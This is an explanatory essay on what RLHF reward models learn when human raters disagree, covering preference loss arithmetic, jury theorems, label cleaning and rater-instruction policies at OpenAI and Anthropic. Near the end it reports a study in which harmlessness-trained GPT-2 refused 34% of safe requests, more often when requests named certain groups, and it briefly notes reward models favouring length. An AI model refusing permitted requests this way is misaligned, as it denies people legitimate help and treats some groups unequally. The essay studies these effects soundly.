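# What a reward model learns when its raters disagree

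## How raters' judgements become a score, and what a definite target would be

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its score for that response. To train one, AI developers show people two or more responses to the same prompt, ask which is best, and adjust the network until its scores mostly agree with people's choices. They then train a chatbot by rewarding it for responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

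The people who judge responses are called raters (papers also call them "annotators" or "labelers"), and they often disagree. Some disagreement is noise, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button, and noise averages out. Other disagreement is patterned, so new raters of the same kinds would split the same way. When developers ask which response is more "helpful" and raters split like this, it is unclear what the network should learn. There may be one standard of helpfulness that some raters misapply, there may be several standards, or the labels may not determine a single target. Deciding between these answers takes some machine learning, which comes first, then some voting theory and a little philosophy of language.

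### From prompts to preference labels

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the three-step version of RLHF that later recipes build on. They started from GPT-3, a language model trained only to continue text. First, about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had hired after a screening test, wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate about 13,000 of these demonstrations. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train the reward model. Third, the researchers applied reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels.

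A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, though much of that data is redundant. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if each were a separate data point, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

Each pair becomes a preference label, a record that one rater chose one of two responses to the same prompt. The label doesn't include the rater's reasons or how the rater understood the question. It usually omits the strength of the preference too. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that even developers who collect ratings on a scale mostly keep only which response won. Ouyang and colleagues used raters who were not the users, told them to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and acknowledged that a rater's guess could differ from what the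 user had in mind.

When several raters judge the same pair, the developers have to decide how to combine their answers. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) counts this as a separate step. The developers can pass on a single verdict, such as the majority's, or the percentage of raters who preferred each response. The arithmetic below shows that this choice can change the score a great deal.

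### From labels to a score

The reward model usually begins life as a language model. The developers remove the final layer, which would have predicted the next word, and put in its place a small one that outputs a single number. To fit that number to the labels they need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses, then

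P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As A's score pulls ahead, the probability climbs towards 1. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every response changes nothing, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. (Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.)

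Training then minimises a loss, which for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + e^(−(s(chosen) − s(rejected))))

A confident wrong prediction costs a lot, and a confident right one costs almost nothing.

Suppose a user has fallen behind on a debt and asks for help. Response X thoroughly explains how the interest builds up, what the lender may do, and what each way out would cost. Response Y is a short plan covering whom to call tomorrow and what to ask for. A hundred raters have to pick the more helpful response. Sixty read "helpful" as fully informative and prefer X, while the other forty read it as usable at once and prefer Y. All hundred apply their own reading correctly.

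Write d for the score of X minus the score of Y. The average loss on this pair is

0.6 × ln(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.4 × ln(1 + e^d)

Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose response X over the alternative, and let d be X's score minus the alternative's. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.693 when d = 0. When d = 2, the model predicts an 88% chance that a rater will choose X, and the loss rises to 0.927 because that prediction is too confident given the 40 raters who disagreed. The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when the predicted probability equals the observed share of 0.6, which happens at d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fitted gap is therefore the log odds of the split, so a 90-10 split would have given a gap of about 2.2.

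Suppose instead that the developers had reduced the labels to a majority vote before training. Every label for the pair would then favour X, and the loss would keep falling as the gap d grew, so the best gap would be infinite (in practice, as large as the network and the length of training allow). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many prominent systems do this and discard the minority's answers as noise.

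There is a further catch once a third response comes in, since each response gets only one score. If X beats Y by 0.41 and Y beats some response Z by 0.41, then X must beat Z by about 0.81, which predicts that 69% of raters will prefer X to Z. Raters are under no obligation to comply. With several readings of "helpful" in play the actual share could easily be 50% or 90%, and then no set of scores fits all three pairs and training settles on a compromise. (Which compromise is a matter of voting theory: under ideal conditions the ranking follows what voting theorists know as Borda scores.)

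The number 0.41 also doesn't show whether the raters hold different standards or apply the same one inconsistently. A different hundred people might all share one standard, on which X is slightly better, but find the comparison hard and pick X only six times in ten. Their labels would show the same 60-40 split and produce the same gap. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In its notation, a response a has a utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden part, and the choice data reflect an average over z. In the debt case, z is the reading of "helpful". X wins every time under one reading and never under the other, so its overall share is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Random error fits the same framework, with z as the error. A network given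 only the text of the responses and the label cannot distinguish the two groups. Doing so would require, at the least, knowing which rater gave which label.

### From the score to the chatbot

In the last step the chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this would drag the chatbot towards whatever odd text happens to score highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and aim to maximise

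average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to where it began.

This step can turn a mild majority into near unanimity. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the ideal optimum, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. (They use the reciprocal of β as their constant.) Suppose the starting model produced only X and Y, equally often. With β = 1, the trained chatbot gives X 60% of the time, which happens to match the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of X are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the user with the debt gets the long explanation 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the plan. Real training does not reach the ideal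 optimum, but it pushes in that direction.

Lambert's book (latest version November 2026) describes RLHF as now just one part of the training that follows once a language model has learned to predict text. Another part uses tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Preference labels remain the tool for requests with no such check, such as help with a debt. Two newer shortcuts do not remove the difficulty. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot straight from the labels, so anything unclear in the labels still affects the result. Other developers replace the human rater with a language model acting as judge, but somebody still has to write the judge's instructions. A well-known example that Lambert reprints tells the judge to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". A judge that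 gives weight to depth and level of detail will presumably favour X.

### Three things that "what the model learns" can mean

People who ask what a reward model learns when its raters disagree often mean different things, so a good answer to one question can seem wrong to someone asking another.

They may be asking what the raters meant when they judged one response more helpful. In the debt case, the raters seem to have meant two things, full information and immediate usability, though some views covered later deny this. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers overlook this meaning when they treat choices as noisy signs of one underlying utility. On their account, people build preferences out of reasons and values, using concepts rich in content, and a single number fitted to the resulting choices does not capture those concepts.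 For example, nobody could recover "fully informative" or "usable at once" from a gap of 0.41.

Or they may be asking about the ideal fit, the function that the training loss would yield with unlimited data and complete freedom to give each response any score. Theorists like the ideal fit because they can prove things about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues both use it to separate how the loss treats disagreement from the effects of a particular network or dataset. In the debt case, whatever the raters meant, the ideal fit scores X 0.41 higher than Y.

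The remaining possibility is the function that an actual reward model computes after starting from a language model and training on limited data. This function can differ from the ideal fit, and even where the two agree on every labelled pair, they may do so for unrelated reasons. For example, X is much longer than Y, so a network that had learned to favour length, a familiar problem in RLHF, would rank the pair as the sixty raters did without representing anything about information or debt.

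*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness labels, on harmlessness labels and on both. The helpfulness-trained models did best on ordinary tests of helpfulness. But the harmlessness-trained models did better on adversarial tests, which penalise responses that look helpful but are misleading or imprecise. The paper suggests that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. That may be right, but the evidence is benchmark accuracy, which does not show what the networks were responding to. Either way, one could not have predicted the result just from knowing what the raters meant by "helpful".

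### Reference and metasemantics

The raters' meaning is the hardest of these to pin down, but philosophy has some tools for it. A word refers to the thing or property in the world that it picks out, as "Kyoto" refers to a city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) presents a standard treatment on which a phrase like "is a Democrat" refers to a function that takes a person and returns "true" if that person belongs to the party and "false" if not. Similarly, "is more helpful than" would refer to a function that takes two responses and returns "true" or "false". A reward model also gives a result for any two responses, so it at least makes sense to ask whether its results match that function's, provided that the phrase does refer to a function.

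Metasemantics is the study of what gives a word its meaning and reference. The same encyclopedia entry compares an anthropologist's job of recording a community's table manners with the job of explaining what about the community makes those its manners rather than some other set. Listing which responses count as helpful is like recording the manners. A metasemantic account of "helpful" would instead explain what gives the word its meaning. Possible answers include the ideas in each rater's head, the instructions the raters received, and how English speakers in general use the word.

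The choice matters because speakers can apparently refer to things they could not identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) retells an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only overheard the name "Feynman" can ask "Who is Feynman?", and the question is about Feynman, even though the speaker knows nothing that distinguishes him from other physicists. If "helpful" works like that, the sixty and the forty could be talking about the same property, and some of them could be mistaken about it. On the older view of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, the description a speaker associates with a name fixes what the name refers to. If "helpful" works that way instead, the two groups are talking about different properties and don't contradict each other, just as two people who mean different men by "Boris" don't. "Feynman" is a name and "helpful" is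 not, so applying either account to "helpful" takes some argument.

### Three questions for any view

A view about what reward models learn from divided raters owes an answer to three questions.

The target is what the scores are supposed to get right. It could be the quality that all the raters were trying to judge, the intentions of whoever wrote the instructions, or the outcome of a fair vote. A target is determinate if there is a fact about which of two responses better meets it. It can be determinate for some pairs of responses and not for others. Both readings of "helpful" would favour Y over a page of gibberish, but they differ on whether X is better than Y.

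*Could most raters be wrong about it?* If the target just is the majority's preference, then the sixty raters who chose X cannot be wrong, and a larger sample would only measure their preference more precisely. If the target is what would actually help this user, all sixty could be wrong, and hiring six hundred more like them would not help. Developers answer this question in practice whether or not they mean to, for instance when they decide to overrule a rater. (Coyne's three roles for raters, as stand-ins for the designers, as sources of evidence and as people with a say of their own, differ largely on this point.)

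*Does it settle cases nobody has labelled?* Almost all cases are unlabelled. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three directions in which a reward model has to generalise: to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to a wider population. Ouyang and colleagues provide some early evidence on the third. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on. The drop is small, but all five groups came from the same small pool of contractors, and a model can predict raters' choices without being right about the target.

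The ideal fit doesn't determine scores for new responses, because a function that can give each response any score is unconstrained outside the set it was fitted to. The trained network, by contrast, scores any text, including a response that combines the explanation with the plan or an answer to someone asking about a visa, even when nothing about the raters, their instructions or their language settles which answer is more helpful.

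## The view that raters share one standard and sometimes misapply it

Much technical work on preference labels assumes that each pair has a right answer and that raters sometimes miss it. On this view, "helpful" works like "heavy". People who lift two suitcases may disagree about which is heavier, and some of them are wrong, but they all mean the same thing by "heavy". Labels are likewise measurements, disagreement between them is measurement error, and developers have to recover the true value from them.

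Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise the assumption that each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the answers of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They grant that this is a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their views are stable, and the labelling interface does not distort those views. Many ordinary comparisons, where one response is clearly better, plausibly meet these conditions.

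An example from Anthropic-HH, a public collection of preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, shows why this view is appealing. A user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other recommendations. One response boasts of expertise in board games and offers to invent a new one. The other suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. The rater chose the first response. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, count this as a plain mistake, and it is hard to think of a standard of helpfulness that would support the rater's choice.

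The debt case is harder for this view to explain. A defender can still say that all hundred raters are trying to judge what would do this user the most good, and that they disagree about the facts, such as whether someone behind on a debt will read a long explanation, or will call the lender without one. These questions have answers even if no rater knows them. So most raters could be wrong about the target, which covers unlabelled pairs as well as labelled ones. Developers have a reason to want this to be true, since it would let a reward model be more accurate than the people who trained it.

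### Why more raters help, and when they hurt

If raters are all measuring the same thing, pooling their answers ought to help. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how much in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the premises of his theorem: one of two options is correct, every voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking it, and voters are right or wrong independently. The chance that the majority is right then grows with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

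Suppose each rater is right 60% of the time. With three raters, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. The same sum for larger groups, and for raters who are right only 40% of the time, gives these figures:

| Number of raters | Majority right, if each rater is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each rater is right 40% of the time |
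|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The majority vote of a large group can be very accurate even if each rater is right only slightly more than half the time, but it can be very inaccurate if each is right slightly less than half the time. Raters might fall below one half on pairs where the worse response looks better, such as a fluent answer with an error that only a specialist would catch. Adding raters then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. You can't detect this from the labels alone, because a 60-40 split looks the same whichever side is right.

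Independence is also a strong assumption. Even raters who never speak to each other see the same two responses and the same instructions, so whatever misleads one of them tends to mislead the rest. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on 80% of pairs, but only 30% of the time on the other 20%, which contain something misleading. The majority vote of a large group will then be right on almost all of the first 80% and wrong on almost all of the rest, so adding raters can't raise its accuracy above 80%. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the average rater's accuracy, which is 62%, would wrongly predict that a large enough group is almost always right. The Stanford entry gives a revised theorem for this situation, in which larger groups still do better but remain fallible.

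All these theorems require a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. According to the entry, this doesn't have to be an objective moral truth, and a standard that people had constructed socially before the vote would do. A more practical problem, according to the entry, is that the question may be badly defined. In a presidential election, people could be voting on who would best promote the public good or on who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Until somebody settles which, "the majority was right" has no clear meaning. "Which response is more helpful?" may be badly defined in the same way.

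Coyne applies this to how developers combine labels. If raters are giving evidence about an objective fact, a majority verdict may be defensible on Condorcet's grounds. If developers want to know a community's spread of opinion, the percentage of raters who chose each label is the better record. Coyne similarly argues that high agreement among raters, which researchers often report as a sign of data quality, is reassuring only if the question has one right answer.

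### Estimating who makes the mistakes

A majority vote counts every rater equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that instead weights raters by their estimated error rates, without needing an answer key. It alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating each rater's error rates, using each estimate to improve the other.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy judge the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 45. Ana is outvoted on 13, Ben on 21 and Cy on 21. A developer running the method starts by guessing that the majority is always right, which makes Ana right on 87% of pairs and Ben and Cy on 79% each.

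Next, the developer uses these rates to estimate the labels again. On the 13 pairs where Ana disagrees with both Ben and Cy, the odds in her favour are 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. The odds in favour of Ben and Cy together are (0.79/0.21)², or about 14, so the probability that they are right is only 68%. The developer therefore counts each of these pairs as 68% correct for them and 32% correct for Ana, treats the other pairs in the same way, and recalculates everyone's accuracy. The new estimates are 85% for Ana and 74% for Ben and Cy.

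Repeating the two steps until the numbers stop moving gives 90% for Ana and 70% for the other two. On the 13 disputed pairs, the estimate has now swung to Ana, with a 62% chance that she is right and the majority wrong. The pattern of agreement is what justifies this. Ben and Cy each agree with Ana on 66 pairs but with each other on only 58, which is what one would expect if Ana were the careful one. (The example gives each rater a single accuracy. The full method gives each rater a table of error rates, with a row for each possible true answer, and also estimates how common each true answer is.)

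The method assumes that each pair has a single true label and that, given that label, the raters' errors are independent. Suppose the sixty and the forty from the debt case judge many pairs, each group applies its own reading of "helpful" without error, and the two readings conflict on a third of the pairs. The method will estimate that the sixty make no errors and the forty are wrong a third of the time. It cannot detect that there are two standards, because its model has no way to represent a second one.

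If you swap every estimated true label for its opposite and adjust the error rates to match, the model fits the data equally well. Ana would then be wrong 90% of the time. Developers avoid this absurd solution by starting from the majority's labels, which means they assume that most raters are mostly right rather than learning it from the data.

### When errors cancel without any correction

Developers may not need to find the bad labels if the errors meet certain conditions, which Siththaranjan and colleagues give in their Theorem 3.2. The theorem concerns a response's average utility over everything hidden from the reward model, such as who the rater was and how tired they were. On a particular occasion, the response's utility deviates from that average. The theorem assumes that these deviations are independent from one response to another and all follow the same probability distribution.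 It also assumes that the difference between two deviations has some chance of landing in any interval just above zero, however narrow. Under these assumptions, the ideal fit scores one response above another exactly when its average utility is higher.

If every response is subject to the same kind of noise, the chance that A beats B depends only on how far apart their averages are, and it exceeds one half whenever A's average is higher. A also does better than B against any third response, so comparisons with other responses can't reverse their order. Ordinary bell-curve noise satisfies the theorem's conditions. If the deviations really are errors, the average is the shared standard, and by the theorem, plenty of noisy labels will still produce a correct ranking, as this view requires.

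Two readings of "helpful" instead produce linked deviations. Suppose X, the long explanation, is worth 10 to each of the sixty and 4 to each of the forty, while Y, the short plan, is worth 5 and 9. X has the higher average, 7.6 against 6.6, but anyone who rates X above its average rates Y below its average. The theorem therefore does not apply, although X still wins, as it should.

Now suppose the plan is worth 12 to the forty, perhaps because they know what it is like to need one. Y's average rises to 7.8, which is above X's. Yet no label changes, because the forty already preferred Y and a label doesn't record by how much. X still wins 60-40 and still gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general point as well: when hidden differences can take any form, no method can reliably recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.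 So the theorem is a good defence of the view if the differences between raters are noise of the right kind, but it can't show that they are. (Researchers have some evidence that a good deal of disagreement is not.)

### Cleaning the labels

If many labels are mistakes, fixing them should produce a better chatbot. Yeh and colleagues tested this by checking the human labels in Anthropic-HH with a committee of eight public reward models that did well on RewardBench, a standard test for such models. Depending on how much the committee agreed with the original rater, they kept the label, flipped it or removed the pair. They then trained one chatbot on the cleaned data and another on the original data. When they compared the two chatbots' answers to 100 prompts, the one trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time.

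This is evidence for the view, though weaker than the number suggests. Ties count as successes, so a chatbot compared with an identical copy of itself could score 100%. The judge was also a model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its instructions were to consider "level of detail" as well as helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate reward model gave the cleaned-data chatbot a higher average score too, 7.32 against 5.30, but that is still a model's judgment. The study shows that when models correct the labels, other models rate the resulting chatbot higher. People might too. But at least five of the eight committee members had learned partly from Anthropic-HH, so they hardly met Condorcet's assumption that jurors are independent. And when the researchers looked at a sample of pairs on which annotators disagreed, they attributed only 2% of the cases to mislabelling.

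In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most consistent method removed a pair when most of a committee of six reward models disagreed with its label. Flipping those labels instead generally did worse, sometimes much worse. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average score was 6.32 without cleaning, 8.48 after removal and 3.18 after flipping.

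That is awkward for the simplest version of the view. If a label has only two possible values and the recorded one is wrong, flipping it corrects it, while removing it discards a usable data point. Yeh and Li's explanation is that flipping fixes only one kind of problem. Many of the flagged pairs they inspected had vague prompts or no real request, and some of the flagged labels were already correct. In other pairs both responses were harmful, so the rater had no good option. A defender of the view can accept all this and say that the standard is definite only where the question is clear. That seems right, but it limits the view to fewer cases.

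Another of their results makes it harder to credit the gains to error correction. One method selected the more complex prompts without using the labels. On Anthropic-HH its win-or-tie rate was 76%, against 70.5% for removal by committee, though the committee method had the higher average score. Better training data can evidently produce a better chatbot even if no one identifies mistaken labels. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure how many good labels a cleaning method discards, because preference data has no ground truth to check against.

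### What if the errors are somebody's standard?

Those discarded labels may not be a random sample. Suppose the committee prefers long explanations and a developer uses it to clean the debt pair. This removes the forty votes for the plan and leaves the sixty for the explanation, which has the same effect on training as taking a majority vote. That is an improvement if the forty raters were mistaken, but if they had a different standard, the developer has removed it from the data, and the removal will look like a success on any check that measures agreement with the committee.

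The same worry applies to methods that change the training loss instead of the data. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, treat pairs with high disagreement as less reliable supervision than unanimous ones. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* goes further, with a loss meant to yield the same model even under severe label noise and to estimate what the "clean" data would have looked like. This robustness is valuable if the unusual labels are mistakes, but if they come from people who wanted the plan, it leaves those people with no influence on the model.

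Defenders have a good reply: errors can have patterns too. A rater who likes short answers might pick the shorter one 95% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. The full Dawid-Skene method can estimate both rates. This rater's vote for the shorter response then multiplies the odds that it is better by only 0.95/0.60, about 1.6, while a vote for the longer one multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.40/0.05, which is 8. The rater's labels can stay in the data, and a vote against the known leaning counts as strong evidence. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, adds another kind of flexibility by letting the chance of a flipped label depend on the pair. Perhaps the forty similarly know what helpfulness is but underrate explanations.

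The forty may be mistaken, but a defender of this view could say so whatever the labels were. One could equally say that the forty are right and the sixty overrate explanations, and a flexible enough noise model could fit the labels either way. To show that one group is wrong, a defender needs evidence from outside the labels. For example, it would help if the forty changed their minds after learning how people in debt had fared with each kind of response.

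Asking the same raters again would expose random slips but not differences in interpretation. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be perfectly consistent. They suggest investigating how raters interpret the word and improving the question where interpretations differ. For the debt pair, developers could ask separately which response is more informative and which is easier to act on. The sixty and the forty might well agree on both answers. The developers would then have a shared standard for each question, but they would still have to decide which standard the chatbot should follow.

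## The view that whoever writes the instructions fixes the target

On this view, developers are responsible for choosing the standard the chatbot should follow, and raters for applying it. Exam marking works the same way. A marker may prefer an essay that the mark scheme penalises, but ignoring the scheme is a mistake, even if most of the other markers ignore it too.

Suppose the developers in the debt case write, "When someone is in financial trouble, prefer the response they can act on today." The short plan is now the right answer, and the sixty raters who chose the long explanation are wrong because the developers asked for something else, though those raters may have understood the user perfectly well. All hundred raters could be wrong in this way. The target also covers unlabelled pairs, as far as the developers' standard does. A reward model could match this target perfectly and still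 serve users badly if the developers chose a bad standard.

### What raters are for

Coyne calls this role *extension*, because raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to settle themselves. A rater in this role should ask what the designers would say, and designers who disagree with a label have no reason to keep it.

Coyne contrasts extension with two other roles. Raters who give *evidence* may know something the designers don't, so a surprising label is a reason for the designers to change their minds. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people there find a word offensive. Raters who exercise *authority* are more like a small legislature. Their choices bind the designers because the raters fairly represent the population, whether or not those choices are correct about anything.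 (The designers probably have to consent to this first.)

| Role | Whom to choose | What disagreement means | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Someone has misjudged what the designers want | One verdict per pair is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Someone is wrong about the fact | One verdict per pair is usually enough |
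| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | People want different things | By a fair procedure, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne argues that no project can combine extension with authority. Raters have authority only if they judge independently of the designers, and the methods that make raters good at extension all reduce that independence: hiring people who agree with the designers, coaching them with worked examples, and overruling them when they stray. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people can accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because the court picked the jurors at random.

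Extension and evidence usually conflict, since what the designers consider harmful and what really is harmful may differ. But Coyne allows an exception when the designers simply want the chatbot to do whatever is really helpful, or whatever the community considers helpful. Raters who extend that wish have to judge by that standard rather than by the designers' own views, so this view becomes one of its rivals. If the developers in the debt case wanted "whatever really helps the user", they have not chosen between the explanation and the plan, and it is again an open question whether "really helps" picks out one thing.

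Coyne gives two reasons why the designers' standard should count. A company has a legitimate interest in how its chatbot talks to people, so extension suits matters of style. Extension also keeps responsibility with the developers, who cannot blame a bad result on the raters' independent judgement. Coyne prefers authority for politically controversial questions, where a few designers deciding for everyone looks elitist. Coyne thinks the worst arrangement is for a company to advertise its raters' independence while quietly keeping control, because responsibility then appears to shift to raters who never had the power.

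### OpenAI's raters and Anthropic's

Two projects from 2022 started from apparently opposite policies. In the first, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", though they acknowledged the influence of the raters and of the customers who supplied prompts. They wrote the raters' instructions themselves and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

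To choose whom to hire, the researchers first labelled some material themselves, then compared each candidate's labels with their own. They looked for about 75% agreement, both on which texts were sensitive and on which responses were better, but they treated this as a soft cutoff and made the final choice subjectively.

The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whom the researchers recruited from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If screening had selected people who shared the designers' standard, the screened group would probably have agreed more. These figures give no sign that screening produced a common standard, though they don't show that it failed, because the two groups may not have faced equally hard comparisons. Still, all 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were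 supposed to do.

OpenAI's published instructions define a helpful response as one that follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. The examples include writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not giving overly long or rambling answers. The last example might count against the long explanation in the debt case if a rater thinks it is *overly* long. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them, which leaves the decision to the rater. The sixty would presumably choose the explanation, and the forty would choose the plan.

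Those instructions come from the final evaluation, where the researchers had raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Raters labelling the training data had been told to put helpfulness above both. The researchers left the design of a model that sometimes refuses requests for later work. So a training label could follow the raters' instructions but fail the standard the researchers cared about most. Anyone who holds this view has to say which set of instructions fixes the target.

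In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" instead of defining the terms. They chose workers who wrote well and had varied, sophisticated conversations with the model, guessing that such people would also judge well. They did not filter workers for agreement. In a later check of about 320 examples, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, though the researchers suspected the sample was poor.

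Coyne classes OpenAI's project as extension and Anthropic's as evidence. The two projects do differ, but "as they see fit" exaggerates the difference, at least for "helpful". Anthropic gave its workers detailed guidance with worked examples. In one, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. A reply that asks for a description of the pets is friendly but beside the point, one that invents a statistic has a serious fault, and one that advises the user to go slowly and give each animal its own space is good. Anthropic also told workers that a user with a difficult personal situation may need empathy, while one who asks for something practical just wants a concise response. A worker who followed that last point might well have chosen the short plan for the user in debt.

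Anthropic's researchers also discussed hard cases with a select group of workers on Slack. Coyne considers this a minor example of a project undermining its own purpose, because the researchers were mixing their own judgement with that of the workers, whom they had hired to use their own.

### Do the designers agree with each other?

Extending the designers' standard requires that they have one. OpenAI researchers had checked this in an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where the task was to compare summaries. They agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, roughly as often as hired raters agree. On cases they had discussed with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time.

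The researchers may have shared a standard all along, and talking helped them notice things they had missed. Or the conversations may have created the standard case by case, so that before each one a rater had nothing to extend. Ouyang and colleagues report that their instructions changed as they "developed a better understanding of what we wanted to measure", which fits either explanation. A developer who only needs a target may not care which is true, since discussion produces a standard either way. But people can discuss only a tiny fraction of the pairs that a reward model has to score.

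Raters can still disagree after seeing examples. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers gave an outside firm, Scale AI, written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves, but still found significant disagreement, even between people who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. They also warned against testing a model on the same raters who had trained it, since success would show only that it fitted those raters' judgements. That warning makes sense only if the target is something other than the raters' judgements.

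### What the "harmless" data contain

Anthropic gave its workers much less guidance on "harmless" and did not define harm. The workers tried to provoke the model into behaving badly, then picked the *more harmful* of two responses. Developers who train on these data treat the other response as the preferred one.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the result. They read 400 conversations to develop categories, then sorted a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 preferred responses into them. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The other 43.7% were harmful, and raters had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

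The auditors did the sorting themselves, with one person per conversation, so the exact percentages are soft. But few of these labels need be mistakes. A string of punctuation really is less harmful than advice on robbing a bank, and the milder of two insults really is the less harmful one. The raters answered the question that the researchers had asked. What the researchers wanted was a model that politely refuses harmful requests, and the question did a poor job of conveying that. (Bai and colleagues acknowledged that collecting the worse response was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.)

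Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older language models on the data. After training on the helpful data alone, GPT-2 refused almost nothing. When the harmless data was included, it refused 61% of unsafe requests but also 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% for the version trained only on helpful data.

Refusal rates also varied with the group named in the request. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe requests containing the term "African American", compared with 20% of those containing "older". Some group names are much more common in the workers' provocations than in the helpful conversations, so the model may have learned to refuse requests because they contain those names. When the researchers removed every prompt with such a term, GPT-2's refusals of safe requests fell from 34% to 23%, but another model's rate hardly changed.

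Presumably no designer or rater wanted this outcome. The training missed the target if the target is what the designers intended, but the labels were mostly correct if it is whatever correctly answers the question they wrote. People who say that the instructions fix the target often treat these two targets as the same.

### Asking for one standard or for many

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that researchers should decide in advance what they want from their raters. *Prescriptive* instructions ask raters to apply one standard written by the researchers, while *descriptive* instructions invite raters to apply their own. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, but a researcher studying how people's views of hate speech differ needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues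 complain that most datasets are neither, because the researchers didn't enforce a standard or set out to record raters' different standards.

The choice also changes what researchers should do about disagreement. Under prescriptive instructions, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and researchers should fix the problem. Under descriptive instructions, disagreement may be what they wanted to measure, or it may be the result of carelessness.

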